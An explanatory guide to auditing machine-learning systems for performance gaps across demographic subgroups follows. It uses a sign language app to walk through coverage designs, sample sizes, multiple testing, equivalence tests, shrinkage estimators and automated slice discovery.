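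Confirming that a group is missing takes more work than confirming that it is present, because somebody has to rule out every image. It takes much less work to ask whether a whole set of images includes anyone from the group. Suppose the sign language team has 1,000 unlabelled clips in 20 sets of 50, and only one clip shows a signer who looks over 80. The team can rule out 19 sets with 20 questions, one per set, and then find the clip in the remaining set with at most 12 more.

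This works for characteristics that people can judge by eye. Workers could spot a left-handed signer, but probably not someone who learned to sign at 15. Their answers on skin tone would need checking because trained annotators often disagree about it.

### Counting pairs and triples

Software testers use t-way coverage, where *t* is the number of factors considered together:

t-way coverage = combinations of *t* levels that appear at least once ÷ all valid combinations of *t* levels

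All 12 possible pairs of levels appear in the small table, so its 2-way coverage is 100%. Seven of the eight possible triples appear, so its 3-way coverage is 87.5%. Yet two of the 12 pairs were maximal uncovered patterns at a threshold of 10. The results differ because t-way coverage counts a combination as covered if it appears in just one case.

In ordinary software, one test case is often enough to reveal a fault. If a program crashes whenever two settings are on together, one test with both settings on will show it. According to *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023), most software faults depend on only two, three or four factors. Testers therefore seldom need to try every full combination. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing relies on this assumption, and that earlier work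 applying it to deep learning aimed to produce varied tests, not to predict how a model behaves. A sign language model, by contrast, may get gradually worse as several mild difficulties add up, and it may fail on one dim clip but not the next.

The coverage figure is an average, so it can hide a gap. Slides from a workshop at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, give an example with four yes-or-no factors. The factors form six pairs with four combinations each, or 24 in all. The tests cover 19 of these, or 79%, but they cover every combination for two of the pairs and only half for another. A team should check which combinations are missing as well as how many.

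#### Comparing the test data with actual use

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the measure to compare two datasets. Their version, set-difference coverage, can show how much of what happens in use is missing from the test:

share missing = combinations of *t* levels found in use but not in the test data ÷ all combinations of *t* levels found in use

If recordings from a trial of the app contain 80 different pairs of levels and the test data lack 8 of them, 10% are missing. The calculation counts only pairs that occur in the recordings, so nobody has to decide in advance which pairs are possible. But if neither the trial nor the test data include anyone in their eighties, the calculation will miss that gap.

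The order of the two datasets matters because swapping them gives the share of tested combinations that did not occur in use.

### Whether missing combinations predict errors

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a model on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, with 10,000 images for each rotation. They described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and which of 25 regions another model assigned it to based on its appearance. They then divided the rotated images by whether they contained a pair of factor levels missing from the training data.

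| Rotation | Share of pairs missing from training data | Images with a missing pair | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 161 | 81% | 96% |
| 30° | 5% | 375 | 51% | 76% |
| 45° | 10% | 1,683 | 18% | 49% |
| 60° | 7% | 2,126 | 10% | 31% |
| 90° | 9% | 3,152 | 9% | 21% |

At every rotation, the model did worse on images with a missing pair, so a missing pair was a useful warning for individual images. But at 45°, the model still got about half of the images with no missing pair wrong.

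The overall share of missing pairs was much less useful. It was 7% at both 15° and 60°, even though the model's accuracy on all images fell from 95% to 27%. The share gives every pair equal weight, but the missing pairs appeared in 161 images at 15° and 2,126 at 60°. The sign language team should therefore also count how many recordings from actual use contain a missing combination.

Cody and colleagues also report the reverse overall score, the share of training pairs absent from the rotated images, and this one did track the errors. It rose steadily from 4% at 15° to 28% at 90°. They had added the 25 regions to have a factor that depends on rotation. In early trials, the link between coverage and error disappeared when they left the regions out, because ink density and closed loops hardly change when a digit turns. A team that does not know what will go wrong may not have such a factor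 on its list.

Cody and Freeman looked for the same link in six datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer. The score usually differed between the cases a model got right and those it got wrong, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset. They also replaced the original features with ones computed to move the classes further apart. This strengthened the link in 10 of 18 comparisons and weakened it in three, all on rice grains.

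Some of the link may come from sample size. Cody and Freeman calculated the share of training combinations missing from the correct cases and the share missing from the errors. A model that is 90% accurate has nine times as many correct cases as errors, and a smaller set of cases will lack more combinations whatever it contains. This could also explain why the link was stronger for more accurate models. The digits experiment does not have this weakness, because it compared accuracy on two sets of images.

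Both studies made the comparison with the training data. The sign language team can do the same to find recordings on which the app is likely to fail. A comparison with the test data instead shows where the team has no test results to rely on.

### Covering every pair with 18 combinations

The number of pairs of levels is much smaller than the 324 full combinations.

| Factors paired | Pairs of levels |
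|---|---|
| Age with skin tone, lighting or speed | 3 × (6 × 3) = 54 |
| Age with dominant hand | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Skin tone, lighting and speed with one another | 3 × (3 × 3) = 27 |
| Dominant hand with skin tone, lighting or speed | 3 × (2 × 3) = 18 |
| Total | 111 |

Each recording contains ten pairs, one for each way to choose two of the five factors, so a well-chosen set of combinations can cover all 111 pairs with few recordings. The set needs at least 18 combinations, because age and skin tone alone make 18 pairs and each recording contains only one of them. The following design reaches that minimum. Each entry gives the lighting, speed and dominant hand for one combination.

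| Age | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | Bright, slow, left | Indoor, fast, right | Dim, conversational, right |
| 30–44 | Indoor, conversational, right | Dim, slow, left | Bright, fast, right |
| 45–59 | Dim, fast, right | Bright, conversational, right | Indoor, slow, left |
| 60–69 | Bright, fast, left | Indoor, conversational, right | Dim, slow, right |
| 70–79 | Indoor, slow, right | Dim, fast, left | Bright, conversational, right |
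| 80 and over | Dim, conversational, left | Bright, slow, right | Indoor, fast, right |

If the team wants 30 cases per combination (the next section examines this figure), it needs 324 × 30 = 9,720 cases to test the full set and 18 × 30 = 540 to test this design.

The smaller design leaves out some combinations of three or more conditions. Skin tone, lighting and speed together make 27 combinations, and each entry in the design contains one, so 18 entries can cover at most 18 of them. Dark skin appears with dim light, dim light with fast signing, and dark skin with fast signing, but no entry has all three. If the app fails only when a person with dark skin signs fast in dim light, this design will miss the failure even though it covers 100% of pairs. Covering all 351 triples would take at least 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 entries, or 1,620 cases.

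#### How many failures such designs find

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured what a pairwise design can miss. They gave four models questions about photographs, changing the image and the wording of the question at the same time. They used five kinds of image change, such as blur, and five kinds of wording change, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They ran all 400 resulting combinations for each question, so they knew every failure that a smaller test would have missed.

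For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed under each change made alone failed under at least one combination of changes. Wan and Wang then compared ways to choose 25 of the 400 conditions, the fewest that can cover every pair in their setup.

| How the 25 conditions were chosen | Share of affected questions found |
|---|---|
| To cover every pair | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
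| In an order learned from other models' failures | About 80% |

The pairwise designs ranked last, probably because they spread the tests evenly over mild and severe conditions. Testing only the severe conditions would also miss failures, since 11% to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 of the strongest combinations failed under some other condition.

The sign language team could start with the 18 combinations and add the ones it has most reason to worry about, such as dark skin with dim light and fast signing. If the team kept a record of errors from an earlier version of the app, that record could help it choose which to add.

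The design also doesn't match the mix of users, so a plain average over its cases can misstate overall accuracy. A third of its entries have a left-handed signer, compared with about a tenth of the population, and signers over 80 get as many cases as those under 30. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) found that test images chosen in this way became less representative as the required combinations grew from pairs to triples and fours. Before reporting a single accuracy figure for all users, the team has to weight each group's results by its share of users.

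### One person, nine recordings

The team needs fewer than 9,720 volunteers to collect 9,720 cases, because some of the factors can change from one recording to the next. Age, skin tone and dominant hand are fixed for each volunteer and give 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 types of person. The same volunteer can sign at three speeds in each of three kinds of light, which makes nine recordings. With 30 people of each type, the team needs 36 × 30 = 1,080 volunteers to fill every cell.

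That is still a lot of people, and some types are very hard to find. If one signer in ten is left-handed, finding 30 left-handed signers over 80 with dark skin means searching through about 300 signers of that age and skin tone.

The team can save effort by recruiting for only some combinations of age, skin tone and dominant hand, while still recording every person under all nine conditions. Suppose it recruits 30 people who match the age, skin tone and dominant hand in each of the design's 18 entries. The 540 volunteers then produce 4,860 recordings, which cover all 27 combinations of skin tone, lighting and speed, including the one that the 540 single recordings missed. Only 18 of the 351 triples are absent, all of them combinations of age, skin tone and dominant hand.

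Filming the same person in bright and dim light separates the effect of the light from that of the signer, as altering a clip does. But nine recordings of one person carry less information than nine recordings of different people, so the cell counts overstate how much the team has learned. Some volunteers will be unable to sign fast. The team should record this rather than press them to hurry, because the app does not need to handle signing that these users never produce.

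### What a full table can hide

Both methods work only with the factors on the team's list, so they cannot find gaps that involve a factor the team left out.

The results also depend on where the team divides a continuous scale. The app's plan counts anything under 100 lux as dim. If the team films every dim clip at about 90 lux, the dim row of the table will be full even though no clip shows someone signing by the light of a television at 5 lux. Narrower bands would expose this gap but add more cells to the table. Alternatively, the team can keep the wide band and check how the light readings are spread within it.

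Someone also has to decide which combinations are impossible, or the list of gaps will include people who do not exist. These rules can exclude real people. In the criminal records experiment, Asudeh and colleagues ruled out anyone under 20 who was not single, although some teenagers do marry. They also give a pregnant man as an example of an impossible combination, but some transgender men become pregnant. Ruling out missing combinations also raises the coverage score. If the test data contain 100 of the 111 pairs, coverage is 90%, and declaring the other 11 impossible raises it to 100% without any new recordings. The team should write down each rule and ask someone from the group concerned to check it.

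A full cell means only that the team has recordings to test. Coverage would stay the same even if the app got every one of them wrong.

### The Johns Hopkins and FDA tool

ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026) reported that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had built G-AUDIT, a tool to find hidden bias in medical datasets. This is a different problem from checking coverage. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool works, and *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version for medical images.

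G-AUDIT looks for shortcuts, which are clues that let a model guess the right answer without learning the task. Suppose the sign language team films half of its word list in a garden and the other half in a hall. A model could use the background to rule out half of the possible words. It would then score well on a test with recordings from the same two sessions, but do worse in people's homes. A table of age, skin tone and lighting could be full and still not reveal the problem, because it doesn't show which words were filmed in which place.

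The tool gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the correct answer. Detectability measures how well a separate model can work out the attribute from the image, text or other input. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut. These are some of the results for 25,331 skin images, where the task was to tell malignant conditions from benign ones.

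| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick scale) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height can correlate with cancer because it can indicate which camera or clinic the image came from, and some clinics see more malignant cases. To estimate how much relying on such correlations could hurt a model's performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images that was as informative as these attributes, trained a model, and then reversed the link between the mark and the diagnosis. In this worst case, performance fell by about 0.2 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

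The score of zero for skin colour means that knowing a patient's skin colour gave almost no information about the diagnosis in this collection. The collection could still have had too few patients with dark skin. A dataset with hardly any would also score close to zero, because an attribute that barely varies cannot give much information. Someone who took the low score as a sign of fairness could therefore miss a gap that counting cases would find.

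A second test used notes in which doctors described patients in stigmatising language. In two of three tasks, the medical specialty was a stronger potential shortcut than the patient's race or sex. Results could still be unequal by race, since about 95% of patients in the children's department were Black.

G-AUDIT also needs a list of attributes, and the analysis of skin images left out any image with a missing value. An expert must interpret the results, because a symptom can legitimately score high on both measures. For the sign language app, the team would run G-AUDIT on details that rarely appear in a list of groups, such as the filming location, the phone model and the date of the session.

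## How many people each group needs

The last section allowed 30 cases for each combination. Suppose the sign language team films 30 left-handed signers over 80, one sign each, and the app gets all 30 right. The cell is full, but the app could still get almost one sign in ten wrong for such people. If the true error rate were 9.5%, the app would get 30 signs in a row right about 5% of the time (0.905<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.05). By the usual 5% standard, 30 cases without an error therefore rule out only error rates above about 9.5%.

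| Cases, all correct | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For all but the smallest samples, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.

### Confidence intervals and power

A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the results reasonably well. If a team repeated its test many times with new people, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. An app that gets 27 of 30 signs right has a measured accuracy of 90% and a 95% interval from about 74% to 97%. With 270 right out of 300, the interval is 86% to 93%. Halving the width takes about four times as many people, so the police face search test would have needed about 240 Black women instead of 60 to halve the width of the interval for that group.

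Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. They also usually work at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent cases needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For accuracies of 95% and 90%, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430.

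| True accuracies | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 95% and 75% | 46 |
| 95% and 85% | 140 |
| 95% and 90% | 430 |
| 95% and 93% | 2,200 |

With 30 cases per group, the chance of detecting the difference between 95% and 90% is only about 11%.

Some groups are too small to show a statistically significant disadvantage, whatever the result. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this "resolution limit" for systems that approve or refuse people. If a system refuses 30% of everyone, a group of 10 shows a significant disadvantage only if the system refuses at least six of them. If it refuses 90% of everyone, the group must have at least 35 people, and a group of exactly 35 shows a significant disadvantage only if the system refuses all of them.

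*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a simulation with a planted gap of 0.15. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs with 5 people in the group and about 95% with 120. The paper recommends calling a group "unresolved" when the test finds no gap but had too few people to detect one reliably. A team should therefore publish each group's size and the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected.

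### Repeated recordings of the same person

These calculations assume independent cases. Ten recordings of one signer are not independent, because a habit that confuses the app in one recording will probably confuse it in the others. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of recordings per person, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike one person's results are. ρ is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than different people's results, and 1 if each person's results are all the same. Dividing the total number of recordings by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

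The ASL Citizen test set had 11 signers. If each had made 1,000 videos and ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, and the 11,000 videos would be as informative as about 216 independent ones. Doubling the number of videos would raise this only to 218, and adding more could never raise it above 220 (11 ÷ 0.05).

Even 216 is too high a figure for comparing ages. Eleven people spread over six age bands leave only one or two in each. If only one person is 75, testers cannot tell whether a result comes from age or from that person's habits, however many videos there are.

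The correlation can be much higher than 0.05. For its 3,914 searches with photographs of 401 volunteers, the National Physical Laboratory gave a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the overall false positive rate. If the searches had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.26 percentage points. The searches therefore gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones, which implies a ρ of around 0.3.

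Ignoring repeated samples from the same person can change a conclusion. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed a test of five speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio snippets from 105 speakers. When they treated the snippets as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate ones. When they averaged each speaker's results first, the separate effects remained but the evidence for a combined effect disappeared.

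Repeated recordings are still worth making, up to a point. This is how many people it takes to get the equivalent of 430 independent cases.

| Recordings per person | People needed if ρ = 0.05 | People needed if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 430 |
| 10 | 63 | 160 |
| 100 | 26 | 133 |

Recording each person ten times greatly reduces the number of people the team must recruit, but going from 10 to 100 recordings per person reduces it much less. The sign language team can estimate ρ from a small pilot before it decides how many people to recruit. The team plans to film each volunteer once under each of nine conditions, so each full cell has only one recording per person. The design effect therefore matters only when the team merges cells or films several words under each condition.

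### Testing many groups at once

Suppose the app works equally well for everyone and the team compares 20 groups with a reference group at the 5% level. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Looking only at the largest gap makes this worse, because the largest of many gaps is often large by chance. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of software that flags harmful videos, therefore tests every pair of groups and corrects for the number of tests.

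Corrections use p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if the groups were really the same. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30.

| Method | Rule | Groups flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Flag every p-value below 0.05 | 4 |
| Bonferroni | Flag every p-value up to 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 | 1 |
| Holm–Bonferroni | Starting with the smallest, compare with 0.05 ÷ 5, then 0.05 ÷ 4 and so on, and stop at the first that is too large | 2 |
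| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the last p-value in the list that is no larger than 0.05 × its position ÷ 5, and flag it and all smaller ones | 3 |

Bonferroni and Holm–Bonferroni keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) leaves overlapping groups aside because they need more care. The Bonferroni guarantee still holds for overlapping groups, but the correction is stricter than necessary.

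Benjamini–Hochberg instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) calls the false flagging rate. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the method to simulated audits in which 26 groups share 1,000 people, and counts both missed violations and false flags. Both counts are needed because every correction makes real gaps harder to find. With 430 cases per group, the chance of detecting the difference between 95% and 90% falls from 80% to about 41% after a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons. Restoring it to 80% would take about 820 cases per group.

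The National Physical Laboratory did not correct for multiple tests, and noted that corrections increase the risk of missing a real difference. It made twelve main comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to about 0.004. The difference in false positives between Black women and Black men (p < 0.001) would have remained significant, but the one between women and men overall (p = 0.025) would not.

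Before release, a false alarm usually leads to some extra testing, while a missed gap can leave users with a product that fails them. It therefore makes sense to use a lenient rule to decide which groups to look at again, then test new people from those groups under a stricter rule.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

At the strictest police threshold tested, the software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. The difference was not statistically significant, because its p-value of 0.051 was just above the laboratory's limit. But the best estimate of the gap is still seven points, and given the standard errors, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 14 points.

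Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit with no findings can mean that there is no disparity, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin, the largest gap it is willing to accept. It then assumes the true gap is at least that large, and passes the app only if the data show otherwise. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction of the gap. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin.

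*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives a worked example. Listeners rated the sound from two models on a five-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25 points. The average difference was 0.115 with a standard error of 0.069, so the 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The models counted as equivalent because this interval lay inside the margin.

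The two kinds of test can give opposite answers. Suppose the sign language app gets 95% of younger signers' signs right and 92% of older signers', and the margin is five points.

| Cases per group | 90% interval for the gap | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.7 to 8.7 points | No significant difference | Not shown to be within the margin |
| 2,000 | 1.7 to 4.3 points | Significant difference | Within the margin |

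A significance test would pass the app with 100 cases because the team has too little data, and fail it with 2,000 because of a gap the team had already decided to accept. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence testing for both reasons, and takes its margins from tolerances in existing regulatory guidance. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), about software that handles requests to health insurers to approve treatment, uses significance tests only for initial screening and then applies a preset tolerance.

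Showing that a system is about equally accurate for two groups takes many cases. If the true accuracy is 95% for both, a team needs about 330 cases per group for an 80% chance of showing that the accuracies are within five points of each other. If the true accuracies are 95% and 93%, it needs about 770 per group. The choice of margin, here five points, is a value judgement, and a team that sets it after seeing the results can make almost any gap acceptable. The people the errors would affect should have a say in it.

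### Getting more information about small groups

#### Oversampling

The simplest remedy is to recruit more people from a small group than its share of users would call for. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about 50 from a group that makes up 5%. The team could instead recruit 430 from that group and 570 others. To estimate overall accuracy, it would then weight the small group's result by 0.05 and the others' result by 0.95. The interval for the overall figure would be about a quarter wider than with a random sample, a small loss of precision in exchange for a usable result on the group.

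Weighting cannot repair every biased sample. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) drew samples from 68,371 user-rated chatbot responses, making rejected responses about twice as likely to appear, and analysed the samples as if they were random. Larger samples did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. If the app's team recruits older signers only through a Deaf club, its intervals will account for chance but not for differences between club members and other older signers.

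Sometimes recordings are plentiful and checking them is the main expense. Suppose a trial of the app produces 5,000 recordings from older signers, and a second program predicts that the app got 92% of them right. A fluent signer checks 200 at random and finds that the predictions are three percentage points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 89%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many checks this method needs. The method doesn't reduce the number of checks needed if the predictions are uninformative.

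*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) also describes a way to choose which cases experts check. The method learns how the chance of checking a case should depend on the program's uncertainty, then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. Ma and Candès tested it on chest X-rays by comparing how common an enlarged heart was in patients above and below 40. The estimates were as precise as if experts had labelled nearly three times as many randomly chosen images. The method can only select from cases already collected, so it cannot help with a group that is missing from the data.

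#### Shrinkage

Shrinkage moves a small group's result towards the average, on the assumption that an extreme result from a few cases is partly luck. A common version is

estimate = average + w × (group's result − average), with w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

where n is the number of cases in the group, σ² is the variance of single results, and τ² is the variance of true accuracy between groups. A large group has a w close to 1 and keeps its own result. A small group has a low w and moves most of the way to the average.

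Suppose average accuracy is 94%, true accuracy typically differs between groups by about four points (τ = 0.04), and the app gets 14 of 20 signs right (70%) for one group. With σ² = 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0564, w is 0.36 and the estimate for that group is 85%. For a group with 350 right out of 500, also 70%, w would be 0.93 and the estimate 72%.

#### Model-based metrics

Shrinking towards a single average ignores what is known about similar groups. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, use that information by building a second model that describes the scores of the product under test. The procedure has five steps:

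1. Fit the second model to everyone's scores, using the correct answer, the person's group and other details such as blood pressure.
2. Check how well it predicts scores for people left out of the fitting. If a simple curve of a group's own scores predicts them better, change the model or go back to the group's plain result.
3. Use the model to simulate many scores for each person.
4. Calculate error rates from the simulated scores.
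5. Repeat the calculation on resampled data to get a confidence interval.

For the sign language app, the second model might learn how much dim light lowers scores at each age, then use this to estimate how often signers over 80 score above 0.8 in dim light.

Miller and colleagues simulated heart disease risk scores for five million people, so they knew the true error rates, and then tried to estimate those rates from samples of 10,000 people or fewer. They produced the scores in six ways, and in each case at least one of their second models was more accurate than the plain method, especially for small groups. But when the scores depended on combinations of characteristics, a second model that treated each characteristic separately did much worse than the plain method on one measure. The check in step 2 detected this. In a further test on 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes,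 the method again helped most when samples were small, though its confidence intervals were slightly too narrow.

#### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues model the accuracy or error rate directly, so their method also works for products that give no score. They start with each group's plain result and describe the group by its characteristics. A group of Hispanic women over 80, for example, has one indicator for each of the three characteristics and another for the exact combination. The description can also include other explanations, such as earlier hospital visits. The method then finds the effects that minimise

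the sum over groups of (predicted result − plain result)² ÷ variance of the plain result, plus λ × the total size of the effects

The first part keeps predictions close to the data, particularly for large groups. The second penalises effects that the data do not support well. Every group keeps its plain result when λ is zero, and all groups get the same estimate when λ is very large. The method picks the value of λ that best predicts held-out data.

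Herlihy and colleagues tested this on diabetes admissions, treating 73,988 records as the truth and drawing samples of 5,000. Combining race, age and gender gave 32 groups. Eight had fewer than 10 people, and one had only six. Structured regression and two simpler shrinkage methods were much more accurate than the plain results and model-based metrics, with the greatest gains in groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression also narrowed the confidence intervals by up to 20% without making them overconfident. For missed cases, though, the intervals remained so wide that they called the result inconclusive rather than evidence of equal performance.

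#### Later work

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) similarly combines effects for each characteristic and each combination, and can also borrow results from other organisations that tested the same model. The researchers tested this on a model that predicts income from census data, with 50 US states and territories standing in for the organisations. Borrowing typically halved the error and helped in all but two of the 50.

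Kawano and colleagues found that the benefit of borrowing information depends heavily on its source. They estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. The raw estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and moving them towards a common average hardly reduced it. Adding information about how difficult the questions had been for earlier models, and grouping related tasks, cut the error to 5.9 points. In their chatbot data, a similar approach halved the width of the intervals for the groups with the least data.

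#### When borrowing hides a failure

In the shrinkage example, the app got 70% of the small group's signs right, but the shrinkage estimate was 85%. If the true accuracy is 70% and the pass mark is 80%, the app passes when it should fail. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method makes groups look more alike than they are, which can make a product look fairer than it is.

The risk is greatest when a failure occurs only in a combination of factors. Suppose the app works with dark skin and with dim light, but not with both together. Borrowing data from people with dark skin in good light and people with light skin in dim light suggests that the app will also work for people with dark skin in dim light. Structured regression can include an extra effect for the combination, but with few cases the penalty may remove it.

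Good average accuracy does not rule this out. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school test results, reports a simulation in which heavy shrinkage had an average error of 6.8 points in cells with three or fewer pupils, compared with 19.3 for a method that borrowed more selectively. But the simulation set the true values of those cells near the average, so heavy shrinkage was bound to do well.

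A team should publish a group's own result and its interval beside any estimate that borrows from other groups' data. Borrowed estimates can help decide where to collect more data, but the team should not pass a small group based on other groups' results.

### Deciding which cells get the budget

No team can recruit 430 people for every cell, so it has to decide where a failure is most likely and where it would do the most harm. Signs that a failure is likely include complaints, failures on altered clips, poor results for similar products, and combinations missing from the training data.

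Severity depends on the kind of error. Roy and colleagues compare three hospital uses of risk scores. When a score is used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a missed case can delay treatment, and in septic shock each hour of delay reduces survival by about 7.6% on average. When a score is used to decide who gets extra support after leaving hospital, a false alarm mostly wastes staff time, while a missed patient may go home without help. When a score is used to predict death in hospital, a false alarm can lead to a premature conversation about the goals of treatment.

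Having to sign again is usually an annoyance for users of the sign language app, but showing "no allergy" when someone signs "allergy" at a pharmacy could be dangerous. The team ranks likelihood and severity from 1 to 3, then chooses the smallest gap it needs to detect in each cell.

| Cell | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Gap to detect | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80, medical words | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 points | 430 |
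| Dark skin, dim light, fast signing | 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 points | 140 |
| Left-handed, everyday words | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 points | 140 |
| Medium skin, bright light, slow signing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 points | 50 |

With 670 cases, the team could give every cell 50, enough to detect a 20-point gap, and then bring the top two up to their full numbers. The test of left-handed signers still could not reliably detect a 10-point gap, and the team should report this.

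The ranks are rough, and multiplying them can give an unlikely but catastrophic failure a low product, so the team should fully test any cell with the highest severity, whatever its product. The team leaves the number of users out of the calculation because including it would put most of the money into testing the largest groups.

The team can hold back part of the budget for a second round to retest the cells with the worst results in the first. Some of those cells will have done badly by chance, so the team should use new people in the second round and judge the cells on the new results alone.

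For some groups, such as left-handed signers over 80 with dark skin, the team may never find enough people to detect anything but a very large gap. In such cases, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends using other evidence, including how the system makes decisions and which features it uses. The sign language team could check whether the app finds these signers' hands in every frame, look for similar people in the training data, and watch a few of them use the app for a day.

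## Searching for failing groups that nobody listed

The sign language team can recruit enough people for every cell and still miss a failing group, because the cells cover only what people thought to list. The team can also look for such a group in the app's errors. If the app keeps failing on recordings that resemble one another, whatever they have in common may belong in the test plan.

A slice is a subset of the data whose examples share a characteristic. Slice discovery is an automatic search for high-error slices that nobody defined in advance. In an example from *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays relied on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often made errors on patients without a drain, including people with an untreated collapsed lung. If the hospital's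 records don't note which X-rays show a drain, sorting the records will not reveal this group.

### How the search works

Suppose the team runs the app on 2,000 recordings of known words and the app gets 160 (8%) wrong. A second model then turns each recording into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar recordings get similar vectors.

A clustering algorithm sorts the recordings into groups. *AIA²* (2026) explains why it should use both the content and the tested model's output. Grouping by content alone ignores how the model behaves, and grouping by output alone throws unrelated inputs together. *AIA²* therefore joins the two:

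combined vector = [content vector, α × output vector]

The output vector holds the probability that the tested model gives to each possible answer, and α sets how much the output counts.

Suppose one group contains 60 recordings and the app got 27 of them wrong (45%), compared with 7% of the rest. Somebody watches the recordings, or a captioning program describes them, and many of the signers turn out to be wearing long, loose sleeves that cover the wrist. Sleeves were not on the team's list. The team now has a hypothesis about where the app fails, but still has to test it.

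### From clusters to named attributes

Methods differ in the vectors they use and in how they produce a description. GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters the features that the tested model computes, separately for each correct answer. For the app, it would compare recordings of the same sign. It then retrains the model to do better on its worst cluster, which raised accuracy for the worst hidden subclass by up to 22 percentage points. On a dataset of celebrity faces, GEORGE fell well short of retraining with the true group labels, but nearly caught up when it used another model's features. The choice of features matters because clustering can only find differences that the vectors record, so it would miss the sleeve problem if the vectors contained no information about sleeves.

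Spotlight (2022) searches the vector space for dense regions where the model's answers are badly wrong. With both GEORGE and Spotlight, the user has to work out what the members of a group have in common.

Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, can suggest a description of a failing group. It uses models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures paired with text and give both comparable vectors. Phrases that describe a group of pictures therefore tend to have vectors close to those of the pictures. Domino groups pictures by their vectors, the correct answers and the tested model's predictions, so the members of a group tend to share the same kind of mistake.

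Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known failing groups. They created these failures by making a group rare in the training data, making an irrelevant feature coincide with the right answer, or giving a group more wrong labels. Domino identified only 36% of the failing groups, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

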